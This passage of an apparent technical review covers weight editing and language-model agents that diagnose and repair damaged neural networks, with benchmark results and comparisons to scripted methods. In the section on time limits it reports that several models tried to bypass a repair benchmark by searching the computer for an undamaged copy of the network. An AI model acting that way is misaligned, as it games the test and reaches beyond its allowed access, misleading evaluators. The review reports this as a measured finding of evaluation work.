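Editing the retrieval layers gave the most durable changes. The old answer was less likely to reappear in multiple-choice questions, or after the researchers retrained the model on half of the original facts and tested it on the other half. Editing parts chosen by their effect on the output often worked no better than training the whole model. The advantage of editing the retrieval layers was clearer for individual athletes than for everyone in one sport. These results support Niu and colleagues' view that a better account of the mechanism can improve an edit. They also show that testing with the original prompt is not enough, since edits at many locations can pass.

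Gu and colleagues, who developed ASTRA, compared the neurons that contribute most to an error with those most useful for correcting it. For each failing program, they calculated a patch that could change any neuron in the selected layers, and noted which neurons contributed most to the patch. They then ranked the same neurons by their contribution to the error, calculated by multiplying each neuron's activation by how strongly its write vector favours one of the two competing tokens over the other.

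The two rankings correlated moderately (0.37 to 0.53), but their lists of top neurons were mostly different. On average, only 15% to 20% of the neurons in the two lists combined appeared on both. Two lists of 100 neurons with 30 in common would give a similar figure, 30 / 170 = 18%, while random lists would give about 2%. The overlap never exceeded 29% in 1,332 cases.

The difference arises because the contribution score depends on what a neuron already writes, while a patch changes what it writes. A neuron that is very active on the failing tokens can therefore be a good place to make the correction, even if it contributes little to the error because its current output is irrelevant.

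This does not make the ranking useless, because many different sets of neurons can carry the same correction. Gu and colleagues therefore judged rankings by the repairs they led to. They selected equally many neurons in three ways and calculated the patch by the same method each time. Two of the rankings used gradients, which include a neuron's effect through later layers. ASTRA's ranking uses only its direct contribution to the output. The table gives the percentage of programs that passed their tests:

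| Model and language | Gradient of the answer's error | Gradient of the token contrast | Direct contribution (ASTRA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniCPM5-1B, Python | 29.8 | 35.6 | 37.0 |
| MiniCPM5-1B, Rust | 64.0 | 68.6 | 74.6 |
| OpenCoder-8B, Python | 25.0 | 27.9 | 61.1 |
| OpenCoder-8B, Rust | 78.8 | 78.0 | 89.0 |
| OxCoder-9B, Python | 40.4 | 42.3 | 46.2 |
| OxCoder-9B, Rust | 82.6 | 85.6 | 80.5 |

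ASTRA's ranking was significantly better than those of both gradient methods in three of the six cases, and never significantly worse than either. Over all six, it was 11.0 points better than the first gradient method and 8.1 points better than the second. Its neurons also needed smaller changes, with a median of 7% to 24% of the write vector's length, compared with 9% to 55% for the gradient methods.

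The choice of neurons therefore matters, but the result only weakly supports repairing an error at its cause. ASTRA's score doesn't depend on whether a neuron makes the wrong token more or less likely, because a patch can work on either kind. The comparison also doesn't include randomly chosen neurons, so it shows that one ranking is better than two others but not how much any of them improves on random choice.

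How the repair changes the neurons made a larger difference. ASTRA normally aims to put each correct token at least 5 logits ahead of its competitor. Aiming for a lead of only 1 reduced the pass rate by 31.4 points. (Language-model agents, too, sometimes find a planted bug and then fail to fix it.)

### Errors with no known location

For an error learned in training, nobody knows which weights a search should find. Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) point out in *LACUNA* that using an attribution method to define them would be circular, because a test against those weights would measure only agreement with that method.

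The researchers therefore decided in advance where a model would store certain information. They continued training two language models, with one and seven billion parameters, on text that included personal details of invented people. They divided these people into six groups and let training on each group's details change only a randomly chosen 5% of the eligible weights, assigned to that group. Training on ordinary text could change all the eligible weights. The researchers then applied unlearning methods to remove the details of three groups and keep those of the other three.

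None of the three existing methods concentrated its changes on the right weights. For email addresses in the smaller model, the most precise method was SimNPO, which trains the model away from the unwanted answers. Its ROC-AUC was only 0.515 (chance is 0.5), but it still suppressed the answers almost as well as a simple method that was given the correct weights and changed only those.

The difference was clearer when the researchers briefly retrained the models on other people's details and then asked 200 times for each removed address. The method that used the known location leaked the fewest addresses, but SimNPO did equally well on phone numbers and driver's licences. The methods also used different training objectives, so the location may not explain the whole difference.

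Real models may not separate information so neatly. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (2026) compares models using the same data and three unlearning algorithms. Models that kept different kinds of knowledge more separate consistently lost less of what they were supposed to retain. Even a perfect search may therefore have limited use if the unwanted knowledge shares its weights with much else.

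A faulty network may also have more than one correct repair. Humbatova, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *An Empirical Study of Fault Localisation Techniques for Deep Learning*, evaluated four tools that look for mistakes in a network's design and training settings, such as an unsuitable learning rate. These mistakes differ from faulty neurons, but evaluating the tools raises the same problem. When judged against one known fix per network, the best tools on average found only 31% of the faults (recall), and at most 23% of the faults they reported were correct (precision).

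Humbatova and colleagues then searched for other fixes by changing the settings step by step, training each candidate ten times, and accepting those that performed at least as well as the known fix. When these alternatives also counted as correct, the best tool's recall was 61% and its precision 41%. Some of this increase is automatic, since a guess is more likely to match one of several answers than a single one. But a tool should not be marked wrong for suggesting a different fix that works equally well.

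A neural network can also have more than one equally good place to make a repair. In the faulty two-neuron network from the first section, the output is A − B when it should be A − 2B. Changing B's outgoing weight from −1 to −2 repairs the network completely. So does doubling B's incoming weights and bias, because this doubles B on every input. A benchmark that listed only the outgoing weight as faulty would count the second location as wrong, although both repairs give the correct output for all four inputs.

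## Language-model agents that debug weights

In the methods described so far, people decided in advance which score to compute and how to change the weights. An agent, a language model that works in steps with tools, can make these decisions as it goes. If an edit fails, it can guess at another cause and try something else. Takehi and colleagues named this approach weight-space programming in a blog post of 2 November 2026. The agent reads and edits a network's weights by reasoning and writing code, and is not allowed to train the network with gradients.

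### What an agent may do

The rules differ between studies, but the sessions look much alike. Fan, He and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, start by having the network answer up to 256 practice problems, and they give the agent the graded answers. At each turn, the agent then takes one of three actions:

- It runs Python code that can load any weight matrix, calculate statistics and save a changed version. The code can't compute gradients or run the network.
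- It has the network answer practice problems with the original weights, the edited weights or both.
- It reads the network's hidden states on texts of its choice.

The agent has 200 code runs, but the other two actions share a budget of 20 forward passes. A "pass" is one request, which can produce up to 512 answers. The agent can therefore inspect weights much more often than it can run tests. The rules forbid edits that only rescale a whole matrix, because these could work like a change to the sampling settings. When the passes or the time run out, the saved edit counts as the agent's answer. An agent that has found nothing useful can withdraw its edit.

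Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same weights can score differently on two runs. A paired test reduces this noise by giving both versions of the network the same problems and the same random seeds. For each of m problems, let d be the share of answers that are right with the edit minus the share that are right without it. The test reports:

- mean change = (d₁ + d₂ + … + dₘ) / m
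- standard error = √(sum of (d − mean change)² / (m(m − 1)))

Suppose four problems give differences of 0.5, 0, 1 and −0.5. The mean change is 0.25, a gain of 25 points, but the standard error is 0.32, so this evidence is too weak to justify keeping the edit. Pairing doesn't remove all the noise. Fan and colleagues found that two answers from the same weights and seed begin alike and then diverge, so they also count how many answers change from wrong to right and how many from right to wrong. If an edit has no effect, the two counts should be about equal.

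### Loops in a small reasoning model

In their main experiment, Takehi and colleagues had GPT-6 Astra repair Qwen3.5-0.8B, the looping model from the first section. In the most successful session, Astra had 50 passes. *'Like gene editing for neural networks'* (Franzen, 2026) reports that the session took 158 turns, 80 Python runs and 20.3 hours, including 4.7 hours waiting for a service to come back.

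Wang, Hsu and colleagues (2026) point out in *A closer look at "Sparks of Weight-Space Programming"* that Astra's prompt mentioned looping as a possible problem but didn't include a fix. Astra confirmed from Qwen's answers that the loops mattered. It then wrote pairs of short texts, one with repetition and one without, and used them to estimate a hidden-state direction associated with looping. Wang and colleagues found that these invented texts gave a much more effective direction than Qwen's real answers.

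Astra then took about eight hours and 28 passes, by Barry's account, to choose where to remove the direction and how strongly. It chose layers 15 and 19. TabbyML's *Weight-Space Playground*, a web page that runs both versions of the model, shows that the edit changes 64 of the 3,584 neurons in each of these layers. Each neuron's write vector has 1,024 numbers, so Astra changed 2 × 64 × 1,024 = 131,072 weights, or 0.016% of the model. The edit is the reversed projection described in the section on repairs.

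The arithmetic shows why so small a change has such a large effect. Let u be the looping direction. The edit replaces each selected write vector w by w − cu, where c depends on the neuron. If the neurons' activations are a₁, a₂ and so on, the block's output changes as follows:

new output = old output − (c₁a₁ + c₂a₂ + …) × u

The edit therefore pushes the hidden state away from looping, and pushes harder when these neurons are more active. TabbyML's recordings of four loops fit this account, since the push was about two to four times as strong inside the loop as in the rest of the same answer. Wang and colleagues conclude that Astra had in effect used activation steering, a known technique that adds a direction to the hidden state while a model runs.

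| Qwen3.5-0.8B | Original | After Astra's edit |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 7.9% | 48.1% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 13.8% | 67.1% |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 21.0% | 62.3% |
| MATH-500 answers that hit the token limit | 93.0% | 33.1% |

*A Bias in Disguise* (Syed, 2026) confirmed the improvement, measuring 52.1% on MATH-500 in a repeat test of the edited model. But the starting point is unusually low. *GPT-6 Astra's 6x Math Gain on Qwen Was a Fix* (Novaknown, 2026) cites an independent run in which the unedited model scored 44% to 52% with thinking mode off, its default setting. A user who only wanted better answers could have switched thinking mode off. The experiment is more informative as a test of repair, since the agent found a small change that stopped most of the loops.

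The control experiment supports this reading. Astra's edits to Gemma 3 270M, which rarely loops, raised its score from 6.8% to at most 7.7%.

The results also did not improve steadily with the budget. With 25 passes, Astra raised MATH-500 to only 14.1%. On IFEval, its edit scored 49.0% with 10 passes, 39.9% with 25 and 62.3% with 50. Takehi and colleagues ran only one session per budget, so it is unclear how much of this variation is due to the number of passes and how much to chance.

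### Strong and weak evidence

The Qwen repair was one of eight experiments in the same blog post. Maier (2026), in *Weight-Space Programming*, sorted them by how much evidence supports each. He could do this because Takehi and colleagues had released every prompt, reply and piece of code.

| Task for Astra | Result | Maier's view |
|---|---|---|
| Stop Qwen's loops | MATH-500 from 7.9% to 48.1% | Strong |
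| Repair a driving policy | From 0 of 256 successes to 1,024 of 1,024 | Strong, but one task and one edit |
| Write a network that plays Breakout | 517 points, against 25 for a trained network | Strong, but shows a different skill |
| Name the game a network plays | 4 of 4 correct | Weak |
| Name the shape a network draws | 3 of 3 correct | Weak |
| Find the sycophantic model in a pair | 0 of 4 from weights alone, then 3 of 3 with attention patterns | Weak |

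The clearest repair apart from Qwen is the driving policy, a network that steers a simulated car. The car has to back up before it can jump over an obstacle, but the trained network never learned to do so. Astra read the network's weights as text, without running any code, and changed 3.5% of them, or about 6,000, in a single edit. The network has 172,000 weights, according to Honnibal (2026) in *The 'Astra can read and write weights to improve Qwen' post*.

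For Breakout, Astra worked out a strategy (calculate where the ball will land and move the paddle there) and wrote weights that carry it out. Maier accepts the score but points out that writing weights this way does not require understanding trained weights. He also misses an obvious comparison with the same strategy written as ordinary code.

Maier is more sceptical about the experiments in which Astra identified networks by reading them. In the game networks, the input channels had labels such as "agent" and "obstacles", which revealed much of the answer. The sycophancy test is closer to finding a fault, because one model in each pair tended to agree with the user. Astra failed to identify that model from the weights alone. After Takehi and colleagues let it see attention patterns on texts it chose, it identified the right model in all three pairs, but random guessing would do the same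 one time in eight.

Takehi and colleagues describe these abilities as well beyond what they would expect from people, but few commentators agreed. Goedecke (2026), in *LLMs are not superhuman at reading and writing neural network weights*, thinks a good human researcher could do all of the tasks, and shows that three lines of Python turn the game networks' first layer into a readable map of the board. Honnibal objects that the post blurs two techniques, since Astra read the small networks directly but repaired Qwen by writing programs. Willison (2026), in *Qwen 3.8 27B on my laptop can interpret model weights, too*, also wants to treat the two separately, and got a much smaller model to do one of the reading tasks. The distinction matters for repair because only the second technique, writing programs, has worked on a language model.

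### Finding a corrupted matrix

Fan and colleagues tested the agent on a fault they had planted in Qwen3.5-27B, a model with 27 billion weights and 64 layers. They overwrote eight rows of the output weight matrix in layer 30's MLP block with random noise, which corrupted eight of the numbers that the block adds to the hidden state. The agent was an undamaged copy of the same model. They told it only that some values were corrupt, as after a memory fault.

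1. The diagnosis showed that the damaged copy got none of 64 problems right. About 30% of its answers ran out of tokens while repeating themselves, and most of the rest were short and garbled.
2. The agent read the hidden states and saw them grow from about 0.5 in the first layer to about 225 in the last. It guessed that the fault lay in the earliest layers, but its edits there did not help.
3. It then compared the largest weight with the median weight in the output matrices of the MLP and linear-attention blocks. In the layer-30 matrix, the ratio was 1,397. In every other matrix, it was at most 162.
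4. It clipped the layer-30 matrix and one in layer 0, which means that it reduced every weight above a limit to that limit. With a limit of five times the median, more answers ran out of tokens, so it dropped this edit.
5. It tried again with a limit of 15 times the median, in the layer-30 matrix and 19 others from layers 0 to 10. In a paired test, the edited copy solved 25% of the problems and the damaged copy none.
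6. It added a change to some other parameters, saw the score fall, and took that change back.
7. A longer test turned 16 answers from wrong to right and none from right to wrong, and the agent submitted the edit.

On 200 new problems, the repaired copy got 33.0% right, compared with 58.5% for the original model, a recovery of 56% (33.0 / 58.5). Fan and colleagues then tested each part of the edit separately. Clipping only the layer-30 matrix gave 55.0%, a recovery of 94%, while clipping only the other 19 matrices left the copy with one right answer in 200. The agent had found the fault but lost much of the benefit by also clipping healthy matrices.

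The repair clips the values in the damaged rows so that they are small enough to do little harm, but they are still random and uncorrelated with the original weights. The repair also raised accuracy on tasks that the agent had never tested. On six sets of questions about images, accuracy was 84.3% for the original model, 7.3% for the damaged copy and 70.2% for the repaired one.

The fault was easy to detect, however. Fan and colleagues first tried noise at 20 and 60 times the normal spread of the weights, but the model still answered easy problems about as well as before. Only noise at 200 times the spread broke it. Noise that strong produces weights so large that comparing each matrix's largest weight with its median immediately reveals the damage. The agent still took more than 20 turns to try this comparison.

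### Edits to undamaged weights

The same model also edited its own undamaged weights. Its main weakness was running out of tokens before finishing many answers. In the first session, it withdrew its edit. The second session used a shorter token limit, which made tests faster. The model compared its hidden states on 20 finished and 20 unfinished answers and removed 5% of the difference from layer 8.

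Fan and colleagues then changed the procedure. Before the agent could submit an edit, a program tested it on 256 problems that the agent could not see, and the agent decided whether to go ahead. In five of the first eight sessions it withdrew. The table shows every edit it submitted, measured on 490 new problems with eight answers each:

| Session | Edit | Accuracy (unedited: 57.2%) |
|---|---|---|
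| Second session, before the change | Remove 5% of a direction from layer 8 | 58.3% |
| 1 | Raise a constant by 3.0 in seven layers | 57.8% |
| 2 | Subtract five times a direction from the last layer | 61.3% |
| 8 | Raise the same constant by 0.5 in all 48 linear-attention layers | 63.8% |

The gain in session 1 is within the noise. The edit from session 8 is the best of the four. The agent raised the constant, which affects how quickly these layers forget earlier text, by the same amount everywhere, so the edit isn't a local repair. Like Astra's edit to the smaller Qwen model, it helps the model finish its answers. The share of answers that ran out of tokens fell by 7.5 points, from 33.6% to 26.1%, while accuracy rose by 6.6 points.

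Fan and colleagues stress that accuracy rose and never fell over the eight sessions. The rise may not reflect steady self-improvement, because every session restarted from the original weights and each new edit replaced the last without being compared with it. Three edits of different quality, submitted in random order, would produce a steady rise one time in six.

### Smaller editors

Fan and colleagues gave the same two tasks to smaller models of the same family. Each model edited its own weights and a damaged copy of itself:

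| Model | Own weights | Damaged copy |
|---|---|---|
| 2 billion weights | No edit | No edit |
| 4 billion | Withdrew its edits | Blamed the wrong layer, accuracy stayed at 0% |
| 9 billion | Accuracy fell from 47.5% to 0% | Named no matrix, accuracy stayed at 0% |
| 27 billion | Withdrew once, then rose from 57.2% to 58.3% | Rose from 0% to 33.0% |

The smallest model made little progress. Nine in ten of its attempts to run code on its own weights failed, and it once described itself as a text model with no weights to edit.

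The two middle models could use the tools but drew the wrong conclusions. In 17 paired tests, the 4-billion-parameter model's edits reduced its accuracy from between 40% and 50% to zero, and it kept adding edits until the session ended. The 9-billion-parameter model tested its edits only on problems it already got wrong, so no test could show that an edit did harm. While working on its damaged copy, it printed the evidence it needed, which was that one matrix had about eight times the spread of any other, but it did not mention this.

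The table can't show how large an editor has to be, because each entry comes from a single session, apart from the 27-billion-parameter model's extra sessions on its own weights. Larger editors also worked on larger networks, which might be easier to repair. Giving all four editors the same damaged network would separate the effect of editor size from that of network size.

### Bugs that hide each other

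An agent can find the layer-30 fault by looking for unusually large weights. Faro and colleagues designed *Bench the Weights* to prevent this. Its 42 damaged networks have between 1 million and 230 million weights, and the agents that planted the bugs had to make the changed weights look normal. Shortcuts such as deleting the damaged part or refitting a layer also had to recover less than half of the loss, and undoing any one bug had to recover less than 20%.

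The small digit classifier from the first section, whose six mirrored neurons are also in the wrong order, shows how two bugs can mask each other. If an agent corrects only the order, the neurons still detect mirrored patterns. If it corrects only the patterns, the next layer still treats neuron 5's output, for example, as neuron 7's. Either bug alone lowers accuracy from 98% to below 70%. Refitting the second layer on 50 labelled digits recovers only about a third of the lost accuracy.

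Each agent had 25 minutes and 50 forward passes per network, and could change up to 3% of the weights. The clock stopped during forward passes. The agent was told only the network's score and the higher score of "another network with the same architecture", not that the network was damaged.

Faro and colleagues tested 19 models, each twice on every network. A network counts as solved at a recovery of 75% or more. These are some of the results:

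| Model | Average recovery | Networks solved |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 80% | 73% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 49% | 35% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 38% | 29% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 33% | 21% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 28% | 29% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 20% | 4% |
| GLM-5.3 | 11% | 0% |
| Mistral Large 4 | 4% | 0% |

Of the 42 networks, 13 were solved only by GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 were solved by no model. No model released before September 2026 solved more than one. GPT-6 Astra, released on 3 September, solved 29%, and GPT-6.2 Astra raised this to 73% on 17 November.

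### Undoing the right edit

In most failed attempts, the agent had located the bugs. By the benchmark's measure, 13 of the 19 models found the bugs in at least two thirds of their attempts. Agents often changed a damaged weight and then changed it back, and in 85% of these cases the score had not improved. GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol kept about half of the edits that brought no gain, while most other models kept between a quarter and a third.

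One text classifier had bugs in two places, and both GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 found the first bug. Fable dropped its correction because the score had not changed. Astra noticed that the corrected layers now behaved like the healthy ones, so it kept the correction and then found the second bug. Astra was the only model to repair this network. An agent needs evidence other than the final score to judge the first of two corrections, and the network's activations can provide it.

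The criterion for "finding" a bug is lenient, however. An attempt counts if the agent edits any damaged weight matrix, or names a damaged layer together with the right kind of bug. In many of these networks the bugs affect several layers, so a guess is often right. When Claude Sonnet 5.5 named a layer, the layer was damaged 84% of the time, but picking layers of the same kind at random would have been right 63% of the time. For GPT-6.2 Astra the figures were 85% and 60%. Knowing which layer is damaged also gives an agent little information about what is wrong with it, since the two models were about equally good at naming layers but Astra solved 73% of the networks and Sonnet 4%.

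Some agents also mistook a symptom for the cause. They often proposed that the network's output was badly calibrated and needed refitting, but this diagnosis was correct at most 11% of the time. Refitting can appear to work on the practice data. Qwen4 Max, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro often reached 75% recovery on that data but almost never kept it on the hidden test.

Even the best agent, GPT-6.2 Astra, follows wrong leads. On one image classifier, it spent 19 of its 25 minutes on a layer that looked faulty but wasn't. It then moved to the layers that new evidence pointed to and repaired the network in the remaining time.

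### More time

Faro and colleagues gave three models different time limits on nine of the networks, with two attempts at each:

| Average recovery | 5 minutes | 25 minutes | 2 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Neon | 11% | 25% | 83% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 28% | 50% | 65% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 14% | 27% | 58% |

The main ranking measures speed as well as ability, and Neon overtakes Sol when both have two hours. More reasoning before each step had no consistent effect, and neither did changing the software that connects a model to its tools.

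Faro and colleagues attribute the gain to the extra time, not the extra passes, because the agents used only a fraction of the 1,000 passes allowed with the two-hour limit. But the median attempt used 93 passes for Neon, 116 for Sol and 303 for Opus, all well above the 50 allowed in the standard test. Two hours with 50 passes might have helped much less, because the agents would have had time to think of more explanations but not enough passes to test them all.

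Six of the 19 models tried to bypass the task by searching the computer for an undamaged copy of the network. Gemini 3.8 Flash did this in 46% of its attempts and DeepSeek V4 Pro in 34%. They could not have found a copy, because the benchmark keeps the weights on a separate system and offers no command that reveals the originals. Attempts that included such a search recovered less than the same model's other attempts. For example, GLM-5.3 recovered 4% when it searched and 14% when it did not. The agents probably started searching when they had run out of ideas about the fault.

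## What an agent adds to a fixed procedure

An agent usually repairs a network by applying a simple numerical operation, such as clipping large weights or removing a direction. An ordinary program could apply the same operation. The agent adds the choice of which operation to use, where to apply it, and how strongly. Researchers can measure the value of these choices by comparing the agent with programs that have similar operations but follow fixed rules.

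### Faults in vision models

Li and colleagues made this comparison on four public vision models. Two label whole pictures, one labels every pixel, and one draws boxes around objects. The researchers gave these models faults that can occur when someone moves a model to a new system. The agent, Claude Opus 5.5, could read all the weights and make 50 requests to run the network, but it could not use gradients or look up an undamaged copy. In the first 42 of the 183 runs, the researchers told the agent there was a fault. In the rest, they said there might be none, one or several.

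The agent repaired 123 of the 162 faulted models, where a repair means a recovery of at least 80%. It left all 21 sound models unchanged, and none of its edits lowered a score by more than 0.03 points. Fine-tuning all the weights on a few hundred labelled pictures, a common remedy, lowered the scores of sound classifiers by between 1.9 and 13 points.

Most of the difficulty lay in the diagnosis. When the agent correctly named the kind of fault and its location, it went on to repair the fault in 115 of 124 runs. It did so in 8 of 25 runs when the diagnosis was partly correct, and in none of 13 when it was wrong.

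### Flipped kernels and shuffled channels

Some faults are easy to undo once the agent has identified them. A convolutional layer slides small grids of weights, called kernels, across an image. Programs store kernels in different orientations, so converting a network from one program's format to another's can flip a kernel along both axes. A kernel with the rows (1, 2, 3), (4, 5, 6) and (7, 8, 9) then becomes (9, 8, 7), (6, 5, 4) and (3, 2, 1). Flipping it again restores it, so the agent only has to find which kernels were flipped.

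Many vision models make this easier because they contain normalisation layers, which store the variance that each channel (the output of one unit across the picture) had in training. The agent can compare it with the variance on new pictures:

deviation of a layer = median over its channels of |log(measured variance / stored variance)|

If a channel's variance was 4 in training and is 8 now, its term is log(8/4) = 0.69. The first layer with an unusually large deviation is the most likely to be damaged. The agent repaired flipped kernels in every run on the two classifiers and the pixel-labelling model, even when Li and colleagues removed this clue by recalculating the stored variances after the damage. In that case, it found that the pattern of large and small weights in one group of layers ran in the opposite direction from the others. That diagnosis and repair took 47 or 48 of the 50 requests.

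Shuffled channels are harder to repair. If a conversion mixes up the order in which a layer reads 256 channels, there are 256!, or about 10⁵⁰⁷, possible orders. The agent has to estimate how badly each set of weights fits each channel, and a standard algorithm then finds the matching with the lowest total misfit. The algorithm is fast, but its answer depends on the estimates. If three channels have typical strengths of 1.0, 1.1 and 5.0, the agent will easily match the third, but a small error in its estimates can swap the first two.

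In the pixel-labelling model, the agent found the shuffled layer in all three runs but recovered the original order in only one. In the other two, it switched off the damaged branch of the network, which restored 27% and 29% of the lost performance. It did better on the classifiers when it knew that a fault existed, repairing five of six.

### How one fault hides another

Li and colleagues also shuffled one layer and flipped kernels in another in some models. The agent never found the flipped kernels in nine runs on a Vision Transformer or three on the pixel-labelling model. It corrected or reduced the larger problem and then stopped, because the remaining loss looked like chance or a difference in the data.

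A small test set makes this mistake likely. If a classifier is 75% accurate on 500 pictures, the standard error is √(0.75 × 0.25 / 500) = 1.9 percentage points. An agent that knows only roughly what the accuracy should be cannot tell a second fault that lowers accuracy by 1.5 points from an unlucky sample. The paired bugs in *Bench the Weights* are different, because correcting the first bug barely changes the score.

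Stored activation statistics help because they do not depend on the score. In the classifier that stores them, the agent found both faults in two of three runs. The Vision Transformer stores nothing comparable. When the researchers supplied statistics from an undamaged copy, the agent repaired 8 of 12 faulted transformers instead of 4, and it no longer declared any of them sound. Even with these statistics, it missed the flipped kernels behind the shuffled layer. Across the study, the agent declared 12 faulted models sound, and none of them had a usable record of its normal activations.

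### A script written afterwards

After the main experiments, Li and colleagues wrote the strongest script they could, using their knowledge of the faults and the agent's solutions. The script finds the layers with the largest deviations and tries a list of corrections on them, such as flipping kernels or swapping neighbouring blocks. It keeps a correction that raises the score by at least one point on each half of the labelled pictures, and it repeats the process up to three times.

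One item on the list came from the agent's diagnosis of an object detector. The researchers had added 6 to the constant the detector uses to score "background". In training, the gradient for each class's constant is the predicted probability of that class, minus 1 if the class is correct. For probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, with the first class correct, the gradients are −0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, which add up to zero. Constants that start near zero should therefore still add up to about zero after ordinary training. The agent found that they added up to 6.03, almost all of it from the background constant, and subtracted the excess from that constant.

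Of 48 faulted models that label pixels or detect objects, the script repaired 30 and the agent repaired 33. Neither edited a sound model. The script repaired one detector that the agent could not. Six of the detector's layers had flipped kernels, and the agent used 36 requests without locating them. The script repaired the detector by trying a flip of the whole group.

This comparison favours the script, because its designers already knew the faults. Li and colleagues therefore tested both on five new kinds of fault, with three models each:

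| New fault | The agent's clue | Agent | Script |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign of a layer's weights reversed | An average with the wrong sign but the usual variance | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Kernels shifted by one position | The pattern of large weights is off by one | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Channels in reverse order | They no longer match the preceding layer | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Pairs of output classes exchanged | A second output layer disagrees | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
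| Two sets of normalisation values exchanged | Values that are mostly negative | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 |

The agent needed a median of four requests. In its four successes, the script compensated for the damage, for instance by recalculating the stored statistics, but did not identify it. However, the researchers chose these faults because the script did not cover them, and adding five tests to the script would remove the agent's lead. The agent's advantage is that nobody has to think of those tests in advance. All the faults were also clean rearrangements or sign changes, so the results may not apply to messier damage.

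### Choosing from a fixed menu

Bolla and colleagues more strictly separated the agent's choices from the operations that carried them out. Their agent was a language model whose exact version they did not record. It chose from a menu which layers to edit, how to estimate the unwanted direction, how many columns to change and how strongly to change them. A program, which the agent did not write, then performed the projection described in the section on repairs. The agent could test up to five candidates on 32 practice questions. The researchers gave the same number of tests to a script with a fixed schedule and to a black-box search, which uses the scores so far to decide what to try next.

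| Accuracy (%) | SmolLM2-135M | Pythia-70M | Qwen2.5-0.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damaged | 2.1 | 0 | 0 |
| One fixed projection | 74.5 | 66.1 | 54.2 |
| Black-box search | 74.5 | 0 | 76.6 |
| Script, five candidates | 74.5 | 66.1 | 75.5 |
| Agent | 74.5 | 65.6 | 76.6 |

The fixed projection did poorly on Qwen and the black-box search failed on Pythia, while the agent did well on all three models. The script also did well on all three, so the agent's judgment was useful but not necessary.

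One Qwen session shows what the agent's judgment contributed. The agent's first candidate scored 12.5% on the practice questions. The agent then kept the same layers and number of columns but estimated the direction from the weights instead of the activations, and the score rose to 78.1%. On the final test, this change raised the number of correct answers from 6 to 49 out of 64. In the other two sessions, the agent kept its first candidate.

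The black-box search also did badly when the damage was wider than usual, but the script did about as well as the agent. With 256 damaged columns in SmolLM2, the search scored 0%, while the script and the agent both scored 73.4%. With damage in four layers, the search scored 29.7%, the script 71.9%, and the agent 76.6%. Each figure comes from a single fault.

The choice of available repair operations mattered more than whether an agent or a script selected among them. Bolla and colleagues damaged five models in three ways at once: they altered an attention head, enlarged the weights of two MLP layers and added an unwanted direction to some MLP columns. Average accuracy fell from 71.9% to 24.9%. Projecting the MLP columns alone raised it only to 25.3%. When the available operations included one for each kind of damage, the agent and a script that tested the same number of candidates both reached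 71.25%.

These operations did little to repair faults that arose in training. After three kinds of harmful training, including training on wrong labels, scripted repair changed average accuracy by at most 0.6 points. A short run of low-rank training on labelled examples brought it to between 72% and 77%. *WeightBench* (2026), a benchmark for weight editing, similarly reports that no agent asked to repair a language model came close to matching a gradient-trained fix.

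### The Qwen loops without an agent

GPT-6 Astra's repair of the looping Qwen3.5-0.8B is the best-known success of an agent, and Barry's linear program has already matched it. Salloum and Ali (2026), in *Tree-Ising*, did slightly better with a discrete optimiser. They allow only one change to each candidate weight, such as reversing its sign or doubling it, so the optimiser simply decides whether to make that change. It looks for the set of changes with the lowest cost:

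cost = γ × push towards looping + disturbance of ordinary text + λ × number of changed weights

A push away from looping counts as negative and lowers the cost. Suppose γ is 1, λ is 0.5, and there are two candidate weights. Changing either one disturbs ordinary text by 1, but changing both disturbs it by 3, because the neurons that feed them tend to be active together:

| Weights changed | Push | Disturbance | Charge for changes | Cost |
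|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First | −2 | 1 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Second | −1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Both | −3 | 3 | 1 | 1 |

The best choice is to change only the first. Real problems have far too many combinations to list, so Salloum and Ali use simulated annealing, a search that makes random changes and gradually becomes less likely to accept ones that worsen the result. Their edit changed 112,630 weights and scored 54.6% on MATH-500, compared with 51.7% for Astra's edit in the same test.

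The optimiser did not discover the fault, though. Salloum and Ali designed their method after reading the records of Astra's session. They edited the same two layers as Astra and made the push 1.6 times as large.

In a second experiment, the program had no agent's edit to copy. For the larger Qwen3.5-2B, it chose the two layers that push most strongly towards looping, excluding the last layer, and used a preset strength for the edit. Accuracy on GSM8K rose from 21.6% to 69.4%. The researchers had settled on this rule using the smaller model, which has a very similar design, so the result shows that a program can transfer a known repair to a similar model, but not that it would find an unknown fault.

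Yao (2026), in *Do We Really Need an LLM for Weight-Space Programming?*, tested how much good operations help an agent by varying its tools. Yao's toolkit calculates edits with four standard formulas, which clip weights, remove or add a direction, rescale channels, or solve for weights that produce chosen outputs. On 15 editing tasks, the agent Kimi K3.1 scored 10.3 when it wrote code from scratch, 29.9 with ordinary linear-algebra tools and 65.7 with Yao's toolkit. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 0.4, 0.7 and 39.6 under the same conditions. Because only the tools changed, much of the agents' weakness was in calculating the edits. Yao still leaves open-ended tasks to agents, such as working out a strategy for a control problem.

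### Memory errors

A fixed procedure should have its clearest advantage on memory errors, because engineers know the kind of damage in advance. Many language models store each weight in 16 bits, with one for the sign, eight for the exponent (which sets the weight's size), and seven for the remaining digits. Flipping the highest exponent bit changes a weight of 0.5 to about 1.7 × 10³⁸.

A program can detect such a weight by comparing the largest weight in each matrix with the median, as Fan and colleagues' agent eventually did. Yao's procedure includes this comparison and then clips every weight beyond a fixed multiple of the median, which requires no test data.

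Clipping cannot find every memory error. Flipping the lowest exponent bit of the same weight turns 0.5 into 1, which may look normal. If an engineer has stored a checksum (a short number calculated from the data) for each block of weights, a program can detect this change too. It can then restore the exact weights from a backup without any diagnosis.

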